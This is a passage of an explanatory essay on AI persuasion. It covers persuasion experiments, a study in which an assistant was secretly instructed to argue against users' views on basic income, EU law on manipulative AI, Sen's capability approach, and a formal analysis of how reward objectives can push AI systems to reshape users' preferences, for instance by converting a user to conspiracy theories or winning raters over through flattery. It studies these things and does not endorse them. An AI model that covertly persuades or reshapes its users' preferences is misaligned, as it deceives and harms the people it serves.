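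Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the position they argued for. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points, although they had chosen the issues and spent around eight paid hours preparing. Random members of the public moved them just under 5. Making the AI write messages as short as the debaters', and as slowly, closed the gap, but coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not.

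The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted, and 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. This matters for the tests of manipulation because the AI argued openly and gave reasons, so it did not obviously bypass people's judgement, yet it could leave them with false beliefs that they had no good way of detecting.

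In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something neutral. Talking to professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by less than 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also could not detect any effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

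All of this came from conversations that researchers had arranged. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant with web search and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other users had an ordinary assistant, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

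The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. The study also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. On that measure, the covert campaign shifted 1% of the vote and the open conversation shifted 21%. The 1% shift is too small to distinguish from no effect, although the campaign's 0.05-point change was just detectable.

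One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the people assigned to the covert assistant never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the arguments was still less than 0.1 points. The covert assistant's relevant sentences came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open assistant.

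Timing also exaggerates the contrast. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, though still less than a third of the open effect. Comparing the two effects a month later would be more informative.

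The covert campaign also had a downside for whoever ran it, because users rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. The result supports Hayek's doubt that a single influencer can determine what people want, at least for one restrained instruction on one political issue. A company might have more success if it trained a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to.

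Both sets of experiments measured opinions about policy or a donation of at most £1. Neither examined lasting purposes, such as wanting to learn a language or change career, so the 1% and the 21% are not estimates of how easily AI could change those. People may hold such aims more firmly than their views on basic income. But basic income was hard to work into a conversation, while an assistant that helps Ruth with her homework every night has a chance to influence her aims each time.

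### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. The European Commission's February 2025 draft of its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply.

First, someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The ban therefore applies to both companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them.

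Second, the system must use techniques that are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. Subliminal techniques, such as flashing images too quickly for people to notice, work outside conscious awareness. Deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The Act does not define purposeful manipulation, but the Commission takes it to mean techniques designed or objectively aimed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. These include techniques that people notice but can't resist, so an open plea could qualify. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn such techniques in training.

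Under the third condition, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission says this requires more than minor influence and excludes lawful persuasion.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause someone significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects accumulate. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

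The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission approved the draft guidelines two days after the ban took effect, and a later version is dated 29 July 2025. The Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* (2026), the amendments that took effect in July 2026 kept every existing prohibition and added two, which apply from 2 December. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reported no formal enforcement action over any prohibited practice as of April 2026.

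The harm condition probably excludes most of the cases discussed here. A single plea that keeps someone online for another minute is unlikely to meet it. The Commission gives the much more serious example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addictive behaviour, which could lead to suicide or harm to others. An assistant that secretly argued about basic income would use a hidden technique, but its small effect on opinion might not count as material distortion, and it would be hard to identify anyone it had significantly harmed. It would also be hard to show significant harm from an assistant that spent a year talking Ruth out of Spanish. Even if a regulator agreed that it had manipulated her, she would not have lost her health or much money, and she would say she was happy with her certificate.

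## Measuring what people are able to do and be

Ruth's contentment makes it hard to show that anyone has harmed her. But an observer could set aside how she feels and what she wants, and ask whether she can hold a conversation in Spanish and whether she ever had a real chance to learn. Sen developed the capability approach to ask questions like these, partly because people can adapt to deprivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, the approach in its narrower use specifies the information needed to judge how well someone's life is going, namely their *functionings*, or what they actually do and are, such as being well nourished, and their *capabilities*, or what they could do and be.

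### From a bicycle to a capability set

Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set out Sen's notation. Person $i$ has some goods, $x_i$. A function $c$ converts the goods into their characteristics, which are the same whoever owns them. A bicycle, for example, carries one rider and needs someone to pedal it. The person then uses the goods in a particular way, $f_i$, which she picks from the set of ways open to her, $F_i$. The result is a list of the functionings she achieves:

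$$b_i = f_i(c(x_i))$$

Her *capability set* contains every such list that she could have achieved, using any of the goods within her reach, $X_i$:

$$Q_i = \{\, b_i \mid b_i = f_i(c(x_i)),\ f_i \in F_i,\ x_i \in X_i \,\}$$

Suppose Leila and Omar live in the same village, own identical bicycles and have no other transport. They ride to the nearest town either to do a day's paid work or to spend the day with friends. Leila can manage the trip five times a week, but Omar has a lung disease and can manage it only twice. We can write each person's week as a pair of numbers, with working days first and visits second, so a week with one of each is (1, 1).

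| | Leila | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | One bicycle | One bicycle |
| Satisfaction with life | 7 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| What they did last week | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Most trips possible in a week | 5 | 2 |
| Number of possible weeks | 21 | 6 |

Omar's six possible weeks are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Leila could have any of these or 15 others, such as (3, 2). If we recorded only what goods Omar and Leila had, how satisfied they were and what they did, we would find no difference between them.

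The last piece of notation is the *valuation function*, $v_i$, which turns a list of functionings into a single measure of well-being. *Sen on well-being* (2011) quotes Sen as saying that only such a function can do this. Suppose Omar thinks a week of only work or only friends is worthless, and his valuation multiplies the two numbers. His week of (1, 1) is then worth 1, the most he can reach. With Leila's options he could have (3, 2), worth 6. Leila likes to paint at home and values (1, 1) above any other week. Omar's valuation is separate from his satisfaction, because he can value a fuller week and still have learned to be content without it.

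### Why the same goods do less for some people

A *conversion factor* is anything about a person, a society or an environment that determines how much someone can do with a given resource. Omar's lungs are a personal conversion factor. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes two poor people, one of whom has a higher income and eats more but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Pregnancy, heavy work and a cold climate also increase the amount of food a person needs.

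Social factors include what other people expect. Adam Smith observed that a day labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Being able to go out without shame costs more in a society where everyone else dresses well. Sen uses this to explain why poverty lines rise as countries get richer, since people may need a higher income to have the same capability.

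Other people's incomes can also affect what someone is able to buy. Basu and López-Calva explain a model by the economist Anthony Atkinson in which workers use bicycles to reach better-paid jobs. Suppose workers' daily earnings are spread evenly between £10 and £20, and a bicycle would raise anyone's earnings by half. A monopolist spends £2 a day to supply each bicycle and charges everyone the same price. The most profitable price is £6 a day, so workers earning less than £12 go without, although a bicycle would add at least £5 a day to their earnings. If the highest earnings rise to £24 and workers are still evenly spread, the most profitable price becomes £7. A worker on £13 now gives up her bicycle because it adds only £6.50 to her earnings, and her capability set shrinks although nothing about her has changed.

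### Fasting and starving

Leila and Omar had the same week, but only Omar had reached his limit. Sen's best-known example has the same structure. Two people are equally undernourished, one because she is too poor to buy food and the other because his religion leads him to refuse it. A doctor who only weighed them couldn't tell who was starving and who was fasting.

*The Concept of Development* (Sen, 1988) offers two ways to record the difference. The first includes the choice in the description of what the person does. Someone who chooses $x$ when she could have chosen anything in the set $S$ achieves the *refined functioning* $x/S$, so fasting is going hungry when the set includes eating. The second leaves the functionings as they are and lets well-being depend on both what the person chose and the set she chose from. Both methods require a researcher to find out what else the person could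 have done.

Losing an option less obviously harms someone who would never have used it. Sen imagines that he can choose among four ways of living and picks the first. If the other three disappear, he still has the life he wanted. Sen gives most weight to the life a person actually leads, but thinks it "not absurd" to see some loss in his standard of living. If Leila fell ill and could manage only two trips a week, she would paint as much as before, but she would no longer be choosing to stay at home on the other days.

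### Well-being and agency

People also have aims that do nothing for their own well-being. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person and argues that neither can be reduced to the other. A person's *agency achievement* is her success in pursuing whatever goals she has. Someone who damages her health to win a political struggle has achieved a great deal as an agent, although her well-being has fallen.

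In *The Standard of Living*, Sen draws a related distinction between *sympathy* and *commitment*. Sympathy affects your own well-being. If another person's misery makes you miserable, helping them can make you better off too. Commitment is helping when you don't expect to be better off overall. Suppose Omar uses his weekly visit to sit with a former colleague who has dementia. He finds it sad and tiring, but he thinks he should go. Persuading him to stay at home might improve his well-being but would defeat his purpose.

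Many endorsed purposes are like Omar's. The difference also matters when measuring freedom, because someone may have plenty of opportunities to live comfortably but few to do what she thinks is important.

### What "reason to value" adds

Sen's later work describes development as expanding people's freedom to lead lives they value and "have reason to value". The word *value* already excludes some wants. Sen points out that "I want it because I value it" is a sensible explanation, whereas "I value it because I want it" is baffling. People can also value things they don't dare to want, so Sen is interested in what they would value "on serious and fearless reflection".

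*Reason to value* adds the requirement that what a person values should stand up to scrutiny. In the version where Ruth gave up on fluency, she values only her certificate. If her teacher was wrong, she may still have reason to value learning Spanish, and a friend could explain why. This standard is close to reflective endorsement and has the same difficulties.

Sen distinguishes two sources for the valuation. In *self-evaluation*, the person judges her own life by her own values. In *standard-evaluation*, researchers use values that are widely shared in her society. Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley did this for Britain in the 1980s by asking people what everyone needed, and found that about a seventh of the population fell below the resulting minimum. Sen thinks each method is legitimate for a different question. He also argues that overriding someone's desires or happiness isn't automatically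 paternalistic, because they may conflict with her own evaluation of her life. The charge of paternalism applies when an outsider rejects that evaluation.

### An open discussion or a list of ten

Sen deliberately leaves open which functionings matter and how much each is worth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* explains that he wants evaluation to be as open-minded as possible, and that dissatisfaction with the resulting gaps led Nussbaum to develop an alternative. She lists ten central capabilities:

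1. living a life of normal length
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity, including safety from assault
4. using the senses, imagination and thought
5. forming emotional attachments
6. practical reason, which means forming a view of the good and planning one's life
7. affiliation with other people, on terms of respect
8. living with concern for animals and nature
9. play
10. control over one's political and material environment

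Nussbaum wants every government to guarantee all ten capabilities on her list up to some threshold, though each country can work out the details and the list is open to revision. The list's main advantage is that people can claim what is on it. If the men of a village decide together that girls needn't go to school, Nussbaum can say that the girls are being denied something they are owed, even if the girls have never thought of going. Because the capabilities are separate, a government can't make up for police violence by building clinics.

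Sen accepts lists made for particular purposes but objects to theorists drawing up a single list for all purposes without public discussion. A study of famine needs a shorter list than a comparison of rich countries, and discussion can reveal capabilities that theorists have missed. People also have more reason to accept a ranking that they helped to make. But discussion works best where everyone can speak freely, and the people whose capabilities are in question often cannot. A list therefore seems better than discussion for protecting people from their neighbours, though discussion seems better for setting priorities once everyone can speak freely.

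Discussion can also settle some questions without complete agreement. Suppose villagers are comparing a week of three days' work and one visit with a week of one day's work and two visits. Neither week is better in both respects. If a day's work is worth $r$ visits, the first week is worth $3r + 1$ and the second $r + 2$, so the first is better whenever $r$ is greater than one half. Villagers who set $r$ between 1 and 4 would therefore all choose the first week, even if they disagreed about the exact value. Sen recommends using ranges of weights in this way, and leaving two options unranked when people's weights lead to different answers.

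He suggests a similar method for changes that alter people's values. We can call a change an improvement if it is better by both the values people held before it and the values they hold after it. The year spent persuading Ruth to care about certificates is better only by her later values, so we can't use this method to determine whether she is better off.

### Why counting options fails

A set of options is harder to value than a single week. Leila's set contains everything in Omar's, so hers is at least as good on any sensible measure. When each of two people has options that the other lacks, the simplest way to compare their sets is to count the options in each.

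Kotaro Suzumura and Yongsheng Xu proved that some innocent-looking assumptions lead to exactly this method. As Basu and López-Calva explain, the theorem is about someone who cares both about what she chooses and about what she could have chosen. It makes three assumptions:

- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change her ranking of a choice from one against a choice from the other.
- Choosing $x$ when the only alternative was $y$ is just as good as choosing $x$ when the only alternative was $z$.
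- For every $x$, there is some limited set from which choosing $x$ is worse than choosing it from all the options there are.

It follows that whenever she makes the same choice from two sets, she must prefer the set with more options, whatever those options are. The second assumption is the least plausible, because turning down a good job to paint is different from turning down a prison sentence to paint.

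In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) give three reasons not to judge a set of options by how many it contains. Some sets are infinite, so counting can't distinguish them. Ten ways of walking to work offer less variety than one way of walking and one of cycling. And many poor options can be worth less than a few good ones. The authors propose ignoring any option that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none, such as hopping to work when one can walk.

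This proposal assumes that more of every functioning is better. In our example, it would discard the week Leila chose, because (3, 2) has more work and more visits than (1, 1). The researcher could avoid this by adding days at home as a third functioning, so the result depends heavily on which functionings the researcher thought to include.

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) values a person's capabilities by the best outcome she can reach. Omar's capabilities are then worth 1. A bus that let him make five trips a week would raise this to 6, while Leila would gain nothing. This helps a town decide whether to run a bus. But on this measure Leila would also lose nothing by falling ill, since her favourite week would still be possible. The measure ignores the loss Sen saw in having fewer options, and the chance that Leila will want more work next year.

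Fayard and colleagues place their measure between two extremes, the best-option measure and a measure of how many equally good options a person has. Their measure includes a function that represents how much the person cares about having a choice. It can therefore account for Leila's loss, but someone must first find out how much choice matters to her.

Capabilities can also conflict. Parikh gives the example of teaching someone to pick locks, which adds to his capabilities and endangers his neighbours. Even when capabilities don't conflict, it can be hard to say what someone is able to do. Basu and López-Calva imagine a party with a hundred guests and ten chairs, one of which stays empty because most people would rather stand. Every guest seems free to sit. They then imagine a hundred polite passengers in a train compartment with ten seats, one of which stays empty because nobody wants to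 seem rude by taking it. The behaviour looks the same, but many of the passengers would like to sit, and they can't all do so. Whether one person is free to sit therefore depends on what the others want. Basu and López-Calva conclude that, for now, researchers may have to evaluate societies by the functionings people achieve.

### What surveys record

Achieved functionings can still show much that income does not. In Sen's figures for 1984, South Africa's income per head was $2,340, more than seven times China's $310. Life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 69 in China. Few people choose to die early, so a gap of 15 years is good evidence that South Africans had less opportunity to live long lives.

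A common way of combining several indicators is the method that Sabina Alkire and James Foster published in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Choose the indicators and set a cutoff for each, below which a person counts as deprived.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
3. Add up the weights of the indicators in which each person is deprived. This is the person's deprivation score.
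4. Count people as poor if their score reaches a second cutoff.
5. Multiply the share of people who are poor, $H$, by the average deprivation score among the poor, $A$.

The result is the *adjusted headcount ratio*:

$$M_0 = H \times A$$

Suppose four people out of ten are poor and their scores are 40%, 50%, 50% and 60%. Then $H$ is 0.4, $A$ is 0.5 and $M_0$ is 0.2. If the worst-off person's score rises to 80%, $H$ stays at 0.4 because the number of poor people is the same, but $A$ rises to 0.55 and $M_0$ to 0.22.

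The United Nations Development Programme and a research centre at Oxford use the method for their global Multidimensional Poverty Index. The index has ten indicators covering health, education and living standards, and people count as poor if their deprivation score is at least one third. The indicators include whether anyone in the household is undernourished, whether the children attend school and whether the home has electricity. These are functionings and resources, so the index would not distinguish a household that is fasting from one that is starving.

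This hardly matters for child deaths, since almost any parent who could prevent one would. It matters more when people want different things. For example, a survey of who speaks Spanish would be a poor guide to who had the chance to learn it. A researcher can test a capability like Ruth's directly, because she could pass a conversation test even if she never used Spanish in daily life. But if she failed, the test would not show whether she had been free to learn.

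### Who judges the reasons

If it matters what people have *reason* to value, somebody has to judge the reasons. The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2006 that Sen leaves this judgement to a democratic process, and that society or its theorists might then restrict people's liberty in the name of their own good. He cited Nussbaum's work as evidence of the danger. Sugden sided with John Stuart Mill, who thought the freedom that contributes to well-being is the freedom to act on one's own desires, whatever they are, within the limits set by a fair initial distribution of resources.

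Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, replies that the critique succeeds only on a narrow reading of Sen's approach and has less force on a broader one. Sen himself criticises the approach, read narrowly, for leaving too little room for liberty. His other work supports this reply. In a 1970 passage that Parikh quotes, Sen says society should give people "absolute freedom" over whether to sleep on their backs or their bellies, even if most of the community disapproves. Qizilbash adds that Nussbaum follows Mill in letting people act on any desires that don't lead them to harm others.

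Some collective judgement is hard to avoid. Parikh imagines a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a bus line and must decide which matters more. Mill's view requires such judgements too. If a fair distribution gives Leila and Omar equal amounts of money, she may still have far more options than he does. If it gives Omar more, someone has decided that his illness entitles him to extra help. Sugden's warning applies more strongly when a town makes people ride the bus than when it only provides one. Sen's phrase doesn't by itself rule out such compulsion, so the approach needs a separate commitment to liberty.

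### Preferences come back in

In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns accepts that the capability approach sometimes amounts to a desire-fulfilment theory. She describes two ways adapted preferences can affect it. First, if a community chooses which capabilities to measure, people with low aspirations may leave out the ones they think they can't have. Second, someone who has an option may wrongly believe that it is closed to her, or that she shouldn't take it. A researcher who looks only at her capability set would then see her not taking it as a free choice that others should respect.

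Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced which sixteen-year-olds stayed in full-time education, even among those who were able to stay. The Ruth who gave up could appear in such data as someone who had a class, a teacher and free evenings, and decided that Spanish wasn't for her.

To address adaptation in small projects, Robeyns recommends deliberating with the people concerned, as Khader does. In large surveys, researchers can check whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender. She acknowledges that such checks can reveal adaptation without always showing how to correct for it. She also warns against concluding too readily that people have adapted.

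The approach therefore still depends on preferences, but less than a satisfaction survey does. Suppose a community has learned not to mind dirty water. The researcher won't measure water if the members leave it off their list, but if it is on the list, the researcher will find that the water is dirty, even if they say they are content.

### Every option and still miserable

The opposite case is a woman with good health, money, education, friends and free time who is miserable. A researcher who recorded only those opportunities would judge her life to be excellent.

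Sen's theory can take her misery into account. Crocker explains in *Functioning and Capability* that Sen counts any state of a person as a functioning, including joy, boredom and fear. Sen also says that happiness clearly matters in a life, though it isn't the only thing that does. If the woman has severe depression and would be unhappy whatever she did, being happy isn't in her capability set, so the set is smaller than it looked.

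The case is harder if she could be happy. Perhaps she would enjoy life if she left her job, but she has never seriously considered leaving. Her capability set then includes happiness, and a researcher who looked only at the set would miss her misery. Basu and López-Calva recommend recording, where possible, both the lives open to people and the lives they actually lead.

Ordinary people don't seem to draw a sharp line between happiness and the rest of a good life. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark asked people in South Africa what makes a life good. Their answers overlapped with theories based on happiness, theories based on resources, and Sen's capability approach.

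The global poverty index has no indicator for mood, so it would miss this woman. A researcher could add one using the same method. Adaptation could still distort reports of mood, but it would affect only that indicator. A cheerful widow without enough to eat would still count as deprived in nutrition, because a good result on one indicator doesn't cancel a deprivation in another.

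## What happens when a system can change the preferences it is scored by

Researchers who compile a poverty index gain nothing if a hungry widow becomes easier to please. An AI system trained on people's ratings, however, scores higher if it serves people better or if it makes them easier to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Alice would be more satisfied if the assistant soothed her health worries than if it spent months reminding her to eat vegetables, so training favours soothing her. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave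 the instruction.

### A model in which the person can change

AI researchers usually model decisions over time as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, the action changes the state of the world with certain probabilities, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

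- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world outside the person.
- $\Theta$ is the set of evaluative states the person could be in. Each one, $\theta$, covers whatever affects how they judge things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$, taken at step $t$, leads to a particular new state of the world and of the person.
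- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that the person would give that step if they were in state $\theta$.

The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected value by the standards of state $\theta$, written $EU_\theta(\pi)$, is the average total score it would earn over $H$ steps if the person judged every step as they would in state $\theta$.

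Each $R_\theta$ can score any step, including steps when the person is in a state other than $\theta$. For example, a man can have firm views while sober about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach. The designer then has to decide which state's standards to use.

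### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in his natural state. Seeing the content puts him in an influenced state, and he returns to his natural state if the system stops showing it. The score he gives each action depends on his state.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
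| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops being one. It is therefore unclear which Bob's preferences the system should follow.

Suppose the developer trains the system to maximise *real-time reward*, where Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the time. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory because natural Bob scores it, but influenced Bob scores the later ones.

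| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

In each row, no mix of the two actions beats the best total. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing scores $10H$ and converting Bob scores $100H - 200$, so converting him scores higher when $H$ is at least 3. A system that finds the policy with the highest total will then convert Bob, even if nobody programmed it to change his mind.

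This result means that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if 100 points from influenced Bob are worth the same as 100 points from natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues use a second example to show how treating the two selves' points as equal can go wrong. In her original state, a person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In her changed state, she gives 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, and leaving her alone throughout earns 15 points over three steps. But influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self gives higher scores to both options. A system that maximises real-time reward would therefore influence her against the wishes of both selves.

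Natural Bob could try to protect himself by giving conspiracy theories −1,000 instead of −100. But influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the contest would have no obvious end.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

People change anyway, so Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy of inaction, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A policy influences someone if it gives a different distribution over the states they pass through:

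$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. This includes influence that is only a side effect and influence that is good, such as a tutor's.

Inaction is easy to define for Bob but harder for a news feed, which has to show something. The researchers treat showing ordinary news as inaction in one example, and they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

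We can't determine which influence is acceptable from the definition or the rest of the model. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to do it whenever she is tired. The numbers are exactly the same as in Bob's example, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases the same way.

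Including Bob's state of mind in the description of the world, so that one reward function covers every case, doesn't help much. The designer still has to decide how that function should score showing a conspiracy theory to Bob after he has been influenced. If the score depends on whatever Bob thinks at the time, the function is equivalent to real-time reward.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven alternatives, using Bob and several other cases. In one case, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it.

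The other case is a recommender that can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. A trusting user immediately responds better to clickbait than to ordinary news, but it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations, and their later scores are lower.

| Objective | Whose standards score each step | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last step, then clickbait |
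| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step | Shows news |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not influence them | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
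| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

The case for **final reward** is that people judge better in hindsight, but it gives the system the most freedom to influence them. It favours converting Bob even with a horizon of one step, because Bob scores the content after seeing it and gives it 100 points. For Derek, the best policy makes him write poetry until the last step and then stops making him write, so that his old ambition returns and he approves of the work he hated.

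**Initial reward** can give a system an incentive to stop people from changing, even though ignoring their later opinions seems to remove the incentive to influence them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one and pulls him back if he drifts away. The researchers call this *reward lock-in*. A therapy chatbot trained this way could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed at the outset but would otherwise have come to question. Derek the poet scores his life at −10 a step, while the system keeps maximising the score his earlier self would have given it.

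**Natural-shift reward** avoids some of this lock-in by using the standards a person would have developed without the system. But the news reader would have stayed trusting without clickbait, so this objective scores every piece of clickbait as a trusting reader would and leaves out the reader's disillusionment.

Constrained real-time reward gets acceptable results in all three cases, but only because it leaves people as they were. It would also stop a tutor or a therapist from doing their job.

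**Privileged reward** works well if the designer picks the right state. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal of this kind, shows how hard that choice is. Even a good choice doesn't guarantee that the person stays in the privileged state, since serving the preferences Derek has in his ambitious state moves him into the unhappy one.

Several existing training methods resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over many steps come close to real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Many other recommenders optimise only one step ahead, which is closer to myopic reward. If a developer learned a user's preferences once, then trained a chatbot for long conversations against that fixed record, they would be using something like initial reward.

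Preference training for language models fits two of the descriptions. If each reply counts as one step, the training is myopic, because it usually scores only the next reply. If each word or part of a word counts as a step, the training resembles final reward, because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it. Anything in the answer that wins the rater over, such as flattery or an air of authority, then raises its score. Carroll and colleagues present these matches as approximate. These comparisons rely on idealised assumptions, such as that the system can tell what state the person is in.

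### Changes that every self would accept

The last objective in the table permits influence, but only if nobody the person could become would object. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be made better by one self's standards without becoming worse by another's, which is why the name includes "Pareto".

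The paper's example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook, or teaching after becoming a teacher. The present Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

Sen similarly suggested calling a change that alters people's values an improvement if it is better by both the old values and the new ones. This objective is stricter because it also requires agreement from the selves a person could have become but didn't. The more such selves a system could produce, the more of them have to agree. In many settings, including Bob's and Diana's, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this as the objective's main weakness. They conclude that a designer must either accept a system that does very little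 or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Bob's system didn't convert him when the horizon was one or two steps, which suggests that developers could prevent manipulation by keeping horizons short. A theorem in the paper gives this idea some support. It applies to simple cases in which the person has two states, the results of actions are certain, and the change is permanent. Suppose the system can get a higher long-run average score per step from the changed person than from the unchanged person. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

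In the proof, bringing about the change takes a finite number of steps and may lose points, but the advantage afterwards is at least a fixed amount per step, so it eventually outweighs any initial loss. Bob's change isn't permanent, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the same thing happens in his case. The theorem applies to good changes too. If students who come to love a subject score their lessons higher, a long enough horizon favours making them love it.

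Clickbait is the opposite case. With a horizon of one step, the recommender shows clickbait to a trusting user because the damage comes later and isn't counted. With a longer horizon, the damage counts, and the best policy is to show news instead. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile to build habits that take many sessions to form, so a developer who lengthens it to get rid of clickbait might end up with a system that encourages addiction.

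The length of a system's horizon can also be hard to determine. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. If a company repeatedly retrains such a predictor on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will converge on the policy that maximises the long-term measure, which makes it a long-horizon system even though it only ever picks the next video.

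After the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That plan also lengthens the time horizon, and could increase the reward for influencing people in ways that leave them satisfied.

### Limits on how a person may change

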